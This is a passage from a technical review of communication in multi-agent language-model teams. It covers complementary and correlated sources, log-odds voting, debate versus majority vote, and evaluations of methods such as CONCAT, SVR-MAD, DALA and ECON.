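The calculations so far involve one receiver and one source. In a larger team, the value of a source also depends on what the receiver receives from the other sources, so a coordinator that scores each edge separately can discard messages that would be useful together.

Take a two-option question, a receiver that is right with probability 0.7, and two sources that are each right with probability 0.65, all with independent errors. Neither source is worth hearing alone, because q is below c. But suppose the receiver hears both and switches only if both disagree with it. It then always gives the majority answer of the three, which is right with probability

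0.7 × (1 − 0.35²) + 0.3 × 0.65² = 0.741.

The first term covers the cases where the receiver is right and at least one source agrees, and the second covers those where the receiver is wrong and both sources are right.

Only the second message improves the receiver's accuracy. The first source disagrees with the receiver 44% of the time, and the receiver's answer then has a 0.557 chance of being right. The receiver keeps that answer after the first message, but the second source is more reliable, with a 0.65 chance of being right. Hearing the second source therefore raises accuracy by 0.65 − 0.557 = 0.093 in those cases, or 0.041 averaged over all questions.

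Even with the right baseline, a rule that scores one edge at a time would remove both edges. CONCAT also groups two dissenters who give the same answer and passes on only their leader's answer, so this receiver would never learn that there were two. A final majority vote still counts both dissenters, and gets the 0.741 without any communication.

If the two sources are copies of each other, the second adds no information and the gain disappears. When both disagree with the receiver, its answer still has a 0.557 chance of being right. A receiver that mistook the copies for independent sources would switch whenever they disagreed with it, and its accuracy would fall to 0.65.

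### Complementary and redundant sources

Two sources are complements if hearing one raises the value of hearing the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. For the receiver above, the two sources with accuracy 0.65 are complements. Two independent sources with accuracy 0.8 would be substitutes, since the first raises the receiver's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, and the second raises it only to 0.864.

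*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proved that one source can lower the expected value of another only if the first could change the decision by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a source that never changes the decision by itself raises the value of a second source from 0.068 to 0.085. The first source often makes one of three possibilities unlikely, which leaves the two that the second source is good at telling apart.

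Two sources can be worthless separately but answer a question when combined. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If each of two experts sees a separate fair coin toss and the question is whether the tosses match, one report leaves the odds at even, but both reports together give the answer. Whether signals are substitutes or complements also depends on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes a pair of signals that are substitutes when the larger reward is for predicting something that each signal reveals, and complements when it is for predicting something that only the combination reveals.

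For independent sources there is a simple rule for combining answers. On a two-option question, give each agent a weight equal to its log-odds,

log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is its probability of being right, and choose the answer with the larger total weight. The rule follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from independent pieces of evidence, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits it to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other rule does better when the agents' accuracies are known.

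With natural logarithms, the receiver, whose accuracy is 0.7, has a weight of 0.85, and each source, with accuracy 0.65, has a weight of 0.62. One source cannot outweigh the receiver, but two can. An agent with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, enough to outweigh five agents with accuracy 0.6 but not six. When all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is best. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this to justify voting among samples from a single model. With m options and equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes log( (m − 1)p / (1 − p) ). If an agent is right 40% of the time, its choice is then evidence for that answer on a four-option question but against it on a two-option question.

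### Correlated errors

Log-odds weights are the best choice only if the agents' errors are independent. With two agents, however, correlation between errors doesn't change the average gain from deferring. A receiver that defers whenever the two disagree always ends up with the source's answer, so its average gain is q − c however the errors overlap.

Correlation does change how often the agents disagree, and how much each disagreement is worth. With c = 0.7 and q = 0.8 on a two-option question, the probability that both are right can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7:

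| Both right | Probability of dissent | Gain on dissent | Average gain | Average gain after a reading cost of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.56 (independent) | 0.38 | 0.263 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.085 |

The last column assumes that the receiver reads only after a disagreement. Greater overlap makes dissent rarer but each dissent more valuable, so the receiver gets the same gain from less reading. CONCAT, which assumes independence, would use a dissent probability of 0.38 in every row.

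With three or more agents, correlation reduces the gain itself, as the copied sources showed. A common measure is the effective number of votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where a correlation of 0.3 reduces eight attempts to 2.6 effective votes.

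Using different models does not necessarily make their errors independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation (rough estimates of quantities). Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to identify which one from the vote alone.

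Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, showed that when voters share errors, the error rate of majority voting cannot fall below a minimum, however many voters are added. They used 174,384 votes by 28 models to estimate how errors overlap. Their estimates explained 96.7% of the variation in committees' losses on new questions, compared with 84.0% for estimates that assumed independence.

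Voting over samples from a single model has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right with probability 0.8 on four-fifths of them and 0.3 on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.70. Voting with unlimited samples raises this to 0.80, because the vote is right on every question in the first group and wrong on every question in the second.

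### Confidence that varies from question to question

Two equally accurate agents gain nothing from each other if the receiver knows only their overall accuracies, because q − c is zero, but they may gain much if each is better on different questions. Suppose one agent is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, and the second agent has these probabilities reversed. Each has an overall accuracy of 0.75. If both state their confidence truthfully and the team follows the more confident agent, accuracy rises to 0.9.

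This requires the agents' confidence to be jointly calibrated, so that an answer given with a confidence of 0.9 is right 90% of the time even among the questions where the other agent said 0.6. Here that follows from calibrating each agent separately, since one says 0.9 exactly when the other says 0.6. In general it does not follow. Suppose four kinds of question are equally common:

| A's confidence | B's confidence | A right | B right | More confident agent right |
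|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each agent is perfectly calibrated on its own. For example, when A says 0.9, it is right on all the questions in the first row and 80% of those in the second, or 90% overall. But following the more confident agent gives lower accuracy than either agent has alone.

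Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this problem affects every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same agent, it is less accurate than the worst agent in some situations. The only safe exception is deferring to an agent that is completely certain. Any other guarantee requires independence or data on how the agents' predictions are related. The rule from the previous section, q − c > k, therefore requires values of c and q that account for both agents' confidence.

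### Debate or vote?

In many teams, every agent is a copy of one model with the same prompt. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much such a team gains from discussion and how much from taking a vote among its agents' answers.

In the mathematical model, each agent has a positive number for every possible answer. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options, and they act like counts of earlier observations. An answer's share of the total is both the agent's belief in that answer and its probability of giving it. In each round of debate, the agent sees its neighbors' answers, usually including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's number each time it sees that answer.

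Suppose five identical agents read one another's answers, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding three right answers and two wrong ones to the counts gives 6 and 4, so the expected belief is still 0.6. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise it to 0.7 and two would lower it to 0.5. Choi and colleagues proved that the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value.

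Voting, by contrast, does improve the result. A majority of five such agents is right with probability 0.683 before any discussion, but only 0.667 after one round of debate. The agents' average accuracy has not changed, but they now tend to be wrong together because they have all seen the same five answers.

The theorem assumes that the average belief among an agent's neighbors equals the agent's own. This is reasonable for copies of one model, but it leaves out the case where a weaker agent listens to stronger ones. If an agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads five answers from agents whose belief in the right answer is 0.8, its expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

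The agents in this model also treat every answer as a new observation and ignore the reasoning behind it. Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn (2023), in *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models*, studied the same kind of mistake in two agents that each see one toss of a coin with an unknown bias, then exchange simulated tosses based on their beliefs. If they treat these as real tosses, both become certain of the same bias, which almost surely differs from the best estimate. They both reach the best estimate if each understands how the other produces its messages.

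A Bayesian agent's belief in the *right* answer is therefore not, in general, a martingale. In the first worked case, with c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a receiver that updates correctly gives the right answer an average probability of 0.58 before hearing the source and 0.715 afterwards.

Choi and colleagues tested teams of five on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and preferences between chatbot replies. These are the average accuracies when every agent reads all the others:

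| Model | Single agent | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.769 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.693 | 0.676 | 0.724 |

Voting's higher average for Qwen came entirely from arithmetic (0.99, against 0.76 for two rounds of debate) and school mathematics (0.94 against 0.89). On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate equaled or slightly beat the vote. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But on arithmetic, the Qwen team's accuracy after three rounds was only 0.67, below the 0.81 of a single agent, so debate seems to have done harm there rather than causing neutral drift.

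The theorem also suggests making right answers more influential than wrong ones. In one test, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. This raised the Qwen team's average after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.829, but it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority as a guide instead. The better one reached 0.763 with two rounds of debate, slightly below the vote.

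Later theories relax the assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and more confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's critique of what it has read, and finds that this belief also tends to rise when training makes the critique favor the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from one another.

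### Shared and split evidence

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes the effect of reading with two rates. Suppose that in each round, wrong agents become right with probability 0.3 and right agents become wrong with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so reading helps a team that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it. For example, a team that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66 after one round, while one that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.81.

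PACE, short for "Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation", also contains a proposition that if the agents' private evidence reveals nothing about the right answer beyond what their shared evidence reveals, their messages can't either. This is because the messages depend only on the evidence and on chance, and processing evidence cannot add information to it. So when agents have the same prompt and no private evidence, an ideal reader with access to the shared evidence gains nothing from the transcript of their debate.

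The proposition assumes ideal readers, which real models are not, so experiments are needed to determine whether debate or sampling works better for a given amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Five agents debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question and were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 independent samples used 13,982 tokens per question and was right 58.1% of the time. The difference of about 1.5 points is within the margin of error, but the data rule out debate being more than 3.5 points better than the vote. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

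The same paper reanalyzes nine earlier studies. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than sampling or single agents given a similar budget. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits of such systems, so this average is not an estimate for the whole field.

Private evidence creates an opportunity for communication to help, but the agents still have to use it. In PACE's split-evidence test, five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favored a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favored the right candidate. These were the results over 200 questions:

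| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 0.925 |
| Random choice | 0.250 |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 0.248 |
| Debate with split evidence | 0.182 |
| Vote of five agents with split evidence | 0.077 |
| Vote of 30 samples with split evidence | 0.010 |

Debate beat voting, but it did worse than random choice and worse than debate with irrelevant messages. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of the items. Adding votes made the results worse because most agents initially favored the decoy, so larger votes chose it more reliably. The test used one small model, and stronger models may share their evidence more fully.

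### Dividing a limited budget

If communication is limited, a second source also uses capacity that the first could have used. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (Salahshour, 2026) studied this with classifiers that each see part of an object and send a few bits to a receiver, which must name the object. In one task, one sender sees the top half of a handwritten digit and the other the bottom half. Two senders with two bits each can send 16 different pairs of messages, the same as the number of messages one sender can send with four bits. The team therefore has no extra capacity, so any advantage must come from the second sender's different view.

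Designing the two senders' codes together raised accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points over designing them separately, because separate codes often draw the same distinctions twice. A simple convention, in which one sender reports the digit's row in a grid and the other its column, achieved about half the improvement. A well-coordinated team may still not beat a single sender with the whole budget. With six bits, two senders made 49.5% fewer errors than the best single sender on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. But when two language models each read half the words of an encyclopedia abstract, the team never beat the single sender by more than 0.58 points.

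Salahshour's mathematical model shows why measuring each agent separately is not enough. Two senders see the same clue to a yes-or-no question, and the clue is wrong with probability ε. Each also sees a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability ρ, the private bits differ exactly when the clue is wrong. Otherwise they are unrelated. With a total budget of two bits, the greatest possible gain over a single sender is

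½ × max(0, ρ − (1 − 2ε)).

If ε = 0.1, each sender can be right 90% of the time on its own, whatever ρ is. The team gains nothing when ρ is 0.8 or less, 5 points when it is 0.9, and 10 points when it is 1, which eliminates every error. Each sender's confidence is 0.9 throughout, because its private bit is uninformative without the other bit. A formula based only on c and q would therefore give the same result for all these teams.

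The same problem occurred with real data. On a text task with 219 classes, a rule that measured the senders separately and assumed independence chose 64 teams. It predicted an average gain of 1.69 points over a single sender, but every team did worse, by 6.18 points on average. Salahshour therefore recommends testing possible partners on the same examples. These senders sent short codes rather than arguments, so the gains and losses may differ in size for agents that converse.

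### Information lost between stages

Some systems pass a task along a chain, with one agent planning, another reasoning and a third giving the answer. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that without new evidence from outside, no such network can outperform an ideal decision-maker that sees all the original evidence. If every agent has the same evidence and the last one sees only a limited message, designing the network amounts to choosing how to compress that evidence.

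The loss from a message can be measured by how far the final agent's probabilities differ from those the full evidence would give. Suppose the full evidence would give an answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. If the final agent can't tell from the message which kind of question it has, it must use 0.7 for both. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the stated probabilities, the average loss on two-option questions is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If forecasts are instead scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the losses at successive stages add up, and no later stage can recover what an earlier one left out.

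Ao and colleagues tested chains of GPT-4.1 mini agents on 200 four-option MMLU questions. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly, while accuracy was 41.2% with two stages, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The conditions were severe because only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-stage chain it was told to analyze the question without answering it. In multi-agent debate, every receiver keeps the question and its own answer, so it can still use them if it receives a poor message.

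On 50 of the questions, a three-stage chain was right 75.2% of the time when it passed on a probability for each option, and 58.1% of the time when it passed on prose. Evidence helped when the model didn't already have it. For questions about fictional entities, access to a database raised a single agent's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. But on the ordinary MMLU questions, an agent with access to Wikipedia scored 87.2%, slightly less than the agent without it.

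### How computation helps without new evidence

These limits apply to a receiver that immediately draws every possible conclusion from its evidence. Real agents cannot do this. Suppose the task is to find two factors of 8,051, both greater than 1. The number determines the answer, so in standard information theory the message "83 × 97" gives the receiver no new information. But a receiver that has not found the factors can quickly confirm the answer by multiplying them.

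*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, although it cannot create information for an ideal observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes a similar approach to the data models learn from.

A message can therefore save the receiver work even when both agents started with the same prompt. But the receiver could also have done more work itself. If an agent finds the factors in 30% of independent attempts and can always check them, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, whether one agent makes all five or five agents make one each and share the results. Sharing is better than repeated attempts by one agent if the others succeed where that agent keeps failing, and if the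 receiver can recognize a good solution.

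## Does the formula improve language-model teams?

CONCAT removes links on the premise that most of them don't help. Ma and colleagues checked this on GSM8K math problems by recording whether each receiver was right before and after reading a source's answer. The receiver went from wrong to right in never more than 17% of agent pairs.

They then tested whether confident dissent predicts which pairs are helpful. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and MMLU, they scored each pair by the strength of the source's dissent, which is zero if the two agents agree. The score had a ROC-AUC of 0.74 to 0.86. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen helpful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

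Part of this success may come from detecting disagreement. A receiver with a wrong answer gains little from a source that gives the same wrong answer, so nearly all the helpful pairs will disagree. If all of them do, and two-thirds of the unhelpful pairs agree, then a score of 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement would have a ROC-AUC of 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.83 without using confidence. On these two benchmarks CONCAT's leaders always disagree, so CONCAT needs confidence to distinguish helpful from unhelpful pairs among those that disagree, and the overall ROC-AUC does not measure how well confidence does that.

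The measure also ignores harm, because a receiver that switches from a right answer to a wrong one counts as "not helpful", just like one that keeps its answer. A score could therefore do well on this test even if the links it ranks highest make as many right answers wrong as they correct.

### Accuracy and speed

The main tests used three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and three benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs. Each team had five agents and two rounds of collaboration, and Ma and colleagues ran each test three times. For self-consistency, they took a majority vote of five answers from one model. These are the average accuracies and times:

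| Model | Single answer | Self-consistency | Full debate | CONCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.90%, 6.05 s | 62.70%, 25.11 s | 65.37%, 93.78 s | 64.97%, 41.73 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.79%, 7.64 s | 85.11%, 30.42 s | 85.34%, 60.43 s | 86.02%, 30.17 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.24%, 24.03 s | 86.95%, 91.45 s | 86.47%, 170.19 s | 85.77%, 98.54 s |

CONCAT clearly improves on full debate. It took 44% to 58% as long, and its accuracy was always within 0.7 points of debate's.

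The evidence that CONCAT improves on self-consistency is weaker and depends on the model. With the smallest model, CONCAT was 2.3 points more accurate, but it took 17 seconds longer and used 1.9 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for self-consistency. With the 14-billion-parameter model, CONCAT was 0.9 points more accurate and took the same time. With the largest model, self-consistency was faster and 1.2 points more accurate. On HumanEval, self-consistency did better with all three models, even though the prompt for CONCAT's final answer includes the results of testing the agents' programs.

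CONCAT was also less accurate than most other kinds of team when the model was strong. Ma and colleagues compared it with eleven other multi-agent arrangements, including five fixed networks and five trained with AgentDropout. With Qwen2.5-72B, ten of the eleven were more accurate than CONCAT, although all were slower. The most accurate, a randomly connected network, reached 88.33% in 172 seconds. With Llama-3-8B, one version of AgentDropout was slower than CONCAT but more accurate (65.79%) and used fewer tokens (1.7 million). The paper's text mistakenly describes CONCAT's 64.97% as the higher accuracy of the two.

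The paper's headline result is that CONCAT is up to 2.02 times as efficient as debate, where efficiency is accuracy divided by time. This ratio gives speed far too much weight. A single answer from Qwen2.5-14B has an efficiency of 9.8, more than three times CONCAT's 2.85, despite being 11 points less accurate. Subtracting a penalty for time, as with the cost k, gives a more sensible comparison. With Qwen2.5-14B, CONCAT gains 11.2 points over a single answer for 22.5 extra seconds, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is less than about half a point per second. With Qwen2.5-72B, it gains half a point for 74.5 extra seconds, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.007 points per second.

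### How much of this comes from the formula?

To separate the parts of CONCAT, Ma and colleagues removed or randomized them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-14B:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CONCAT | 77.78% | 94.10% | 86.19% | 86.02% | 30.17 s |
| Random edge removal | 79.08% | 93.98% | 84.30% | 85.79% | 26.95 s |
| No edge removal | 75.82% | 94.57% | 85.40% | 85.26% | 32.04 s |
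| Random leaders and random edge removal | 75.82% | 93.91% | 84.30% | 84.68% | 26.72 s |
| No grouping | 74.51% | 94.22% | 84.85% | 84.53% | 46.74 s |

The second row is the best test of the formula, because it removes edges at random and keeps everything else the same. The formula scored 0.23 points higher than random removal on average and took three seconds longer. On MMLU it scored 1.3 points lower, which Ma and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated confidence. Random removal also scored higher on their measure of efficiency, 3.18 to 2.85.

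A difference of 0.23 points is too small to count as evidence for the formula. Almost all the MMLU scores in the paper are consistent with three runs over 153 questions, and on a set that size 1.3 points is two questions per run. Small changes to the formula also affect accuracy more than replacing it does. Ma and colleagues picked the weight of 0.2 for its accuracy on these same benchmarks. Without the smallest of their five weights, which did badly, the average is 85.75%, slightly below the 85.79% for random removal.

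Most of the speedup comes from grouping the agents. Debate took 60 seconds, while grouping the agents and keeping every edge between leaders took 32. Removing edges with the formula saved only two more seconds. Confidence seems to help in a simpler way that doesn't use the formula. Choosing the most confident agent in each group as leader scored 1.1 points higher than choosing leaders at random.

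Even a useful formula could have little effect on these averages. If all five agents agree, there are no edges to score, and this must happen often on GSM8K, where every version is right about 94% of the time. The language model also reads all the agents' outputs in a final call, so it can recover an answer that a leader didn't see because an edge was removed. A fairer test would compare the formula with random removal only on questions where leaders disagree, and the formula might do better there. The current results show a gain from CONCAT's formula of at most a fraction of a point, with one model.

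All three models date from 2024. Xie and colleagues, whose "protocol tax" came up earlier, provide some indirect evidence from newer ones. A larger model's messages helped the receiver on ContextBench and hurt it on ToolSandbox, but both effects reversed when the same kind of model as the receiver wrote the messages. With these messages, accuracy on ContextBench was 0.565, compared with 0.633 without messages, and accuracy on ToolSandbox was 0.917, compared with 0.889, a gain of only two correct steps out of 72. A message's value therefore depended on the task and on the pairing of sender and receiver, which a formula whose only inputs are two confidences cannot represent.

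### Testing an answer by challenging it

CONCAT relies on confidence measured before the agents communicate. In *SVR-MAD*, Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026) examined how well such signals work as questions get harder. They gave olympiad-level math problems from IMO-AnswerBench to teams of six agents, using two models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They ranked the agents by three signals: the probability of the least likely token, the confidence the model reported, and perplexity, which reflects average token probability, much like CONCAT's measure.

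When at least four of the six agents were right, the top-ranked agent was right 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the signal and the model. When only one agent was right, which is when a team most needs to identify the right answer, the top-ranked agent was right 5% to 34% of the time. Choosing an agent at random on those questions would have succeeded 17% of the time, so in the worst case ranking agents by confidence was worse than choosing at random.

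SVR-MAD looks instead at whether an agent keeps its answer after reading a challenge. Its survival rate is

(times kept − times changed) / number of challenges,

so an agent that keeps its answer in three challenges out of four has a rate of 0.5. On the questions where one agent was right, the agent with the highest survival rate was right 47% to 49% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, an agent that keeps its answer when challenged is more likely to be right, provided that right agents keep their answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that an agent has an even chance of being right, and that right agents keep their answers 80% of the time when challenged and wrong agents 40% of the time. If each challenge is an independent test, the probability that the agent is right rises to 0.67 after one survived challenge, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three. If wrong agents kept their answers as often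 as right ones, the probability would stay at 0.5. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can survive with a wrong answer.

The system starts with the agent that ranks best by initial confidence and has it read the strongest answers that differ from its own, one at a time. If the agent keeps its answer after reading every one of them, and has read at least two (three for DeepSeek-V3.1), the system accepts that answer and stops. Otherwise it moves to the agent that now has the highest score. If the budget runs out, the system takes a majority vote. These messages are useful even when the receiver keeps its answer, because the system learns from the receiver's reaction.

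Jiang and colleagues compared SVR-MAD with other ways of cutting back debate, on the math problems and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. They left out questions on which all six agents had agreed. The table gives accuracy and tokens per question:

| | Vote of six | Most accurate rival debate | SVR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, math | 36.7%, 45,400 | 42.1%, 131,400 | 42.8%, 82,100 |
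| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 13.9%, 14,100 | 21.0%, 67,700 | 21.4%, 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, math | 31.8%, 20,200 | 40.1%, 234,600 | 41.5%, 91,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 14.1%, 9,800 | 16.7%, 71,700 | 16.7%, 30,300 |

SVR-MAD matched or beat the best competing method while using 38% to 61% fewer tokens. To test whether the survival rate was responsible, Jiang and colleagues kept the procedure but scored agents by their confidence after each challenge. Scoring by survival rate was up to 8.75 points more accurate on the math problems with the same number of tokens. This is much better evidence for a scoring rule than CONCAT's 0.23 points. But SVR-MAD used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens as the vote, and the comparison did not include a larger vote that used as many tokens as SVR-MAD.

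### Setting a price before speaking

Another approach is to have agents bid for the right to send messages. *Cost-Effective Communication*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, does this with an auction called DALA. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The system compares this value with those of the other drafts and divides it by the message's length to get the agent's bid. It then selects the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within a token budget.

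Each winner pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total of the other agents' winning bids. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens and three agents bid 5, 4 and 3 for messages of 60, 50 and 40 tokens. The first and third win, with bids totalling 8. Without the first agent, the second and third would have won, with bids totalling 7. With the first agent present, the others' winning bids total only 3, so it pays 4. The third pays nothing because its message displaced no other message. During training, the system subtracts these payments from the agents' rewards, which teaches them not to send messages when they have little to add.

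The auction is flawed because it counts length twice, in the bid and again in the budget. Dividing value by length gives a 100-token message with a value of 2 a bid of 0.02, and a 10-token message with a value of 0.3 a bid of 0.03. If the budget is 100 tokens, the short message wins and the long one no longer fits, though it is nearly seven times as valuable.

DALA nevertheless did well in tests with a version of GPT-4 from 2023. It scored 96.18% on GSM8K with about 6.2 million tokens, while debate scored 90.23% with 22 million. On MMLU, the scores were closer, at 84.32% for DALA and 83.69% for debate. The paper gives two figures for DALA's MMLU tokens, 380,000 and 181,000, but both are far below debate's 1.5 million. With a tight budget, agents stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% when the budget was ten times larger.

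When Fan and colleagues replaced the estimates of value with a simple rule, such as bidding by length, accuracy on MMLU fell to 75.77%, below the 82.14% of a single agent. They had divided the information needed to answer each question among the agents, so that none could answer alone. Messages in such a team carry new evidence, unlike those between CONCAT's agents, which all see the whole question.

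Value-of-information rules don't need an auction. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to test their rule for questioning a user on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the competitors had the advantage of thresholds tuned for each task and cost.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In the guessing games with Gemini-2.5-Flash, it beat the best competitor by 1.36 units of reward when the penalty was 0.05 per question, but lost by 0.90 when it was 0.10. At 0.20, its reward was −0.96, compared with 0 for an agent that asked nothing. A rule that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should not, on average, do worse than asking nothing. The negative reward suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. Its stated probabilities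 were less reliable for medical diagnoses, where a right answer was worth most, than for guessing animals.

A similar rule can help one model decide whether to question another before sending it a task. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, the sender does not know which of five models will receive its message, and can ask a test question to find out more. Without test questions, receivers misidentified the task 3.84% of the time. If the sender had known which model it was addressing, the rate would have been 3.77%, so there was little to gain. A rule that asked only when the reply could change the message asked in a fifth of cases and lowered the rate to 3.79%. Asking the same number of questions, chosen to reveal the most about the receiver's identity, lowered it only to 3.83%.

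The same experiments included an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule, which never triggered a question and had an error rate of 4.42%. The rule relied on a language model's estimates of utility, which were so coarse that one message always rated at least as high as the others for every receiver. Rewriting the messages helped far more than any questioning. In a separate test, it reduced the error rate from 4.16% to 2.31%, mostly by adding a line stating what kind of answer the sender wanted.

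### Coordinating through beliefs about others

If agents could predict one another well enough, they might need few messages. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explored this idea a year before the protocol-tax study, with which it shares several authors. It describes a system called ECON, in which three agents answer a question without seeing one another's answers. A coordinating model first sends them a strategy of about 50 tokens, then combines their answers into one.

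Training aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best available given its beliefs about the others. Each agent has a small "belief network" that takes in its past actions and observations. The network's output is two numbers, which is much simpler than the beliefs in Baker and colleagues' model. One number controls how random the agent's choice of words is, and the other how strongly it avoids repetition.

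With Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, ECON answered 81.47% of the questions correctly, using 1,630 tokens per question. Three rounds of debate scored 71.58% with 2,155 tokens, and a vote among 64 answers scored 67.39% with 11,917. Across three models and three math benchmarks, ECON used 21.4% fewer tokens than debate on average.

Xie and colleagues also let ECON's agents, which had already trained together, exchange their answers directly. This improved performance very little. The average gain over the six tests was 0.6 percentage points (a relative increase of 1.1%), and accuracy fell in two of them, while token use rose by 42.4%.

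The coordinator's short message made a much bigger difference. Without it, ECON's accuracy on MATH was 71.35%, about the same as debate's. With a detailed strategy from the coordinator instead, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 72.31%. Most of ECON's advantage on this benchmark therefore depended on sending one brief message to every agent before any of them began.

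## Do language-model agents report and use information as the theory assumes?

The theory assumes that a source knows how likely it is to be right and sends what the receiver lacks, and that the receiver updates its beliefs by the right amount. Language models fall short at every step, though some failures harm a team much more than others.

### Why token probabilities can mislead

CONCAT uses average token probability as its measure of confidence, which reflects how predictable the wording was, given the question and the text the model had already written. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and at one of them the model is evenly split between adding two numbers and subtracting them. If that token has a probability of 0.5 and the others each have 0.99, the average is 0.985, even though the model had only an even chance of choosing the right operation. The rest of the solution can be just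 as predictable after a wrong choice as after a right one.

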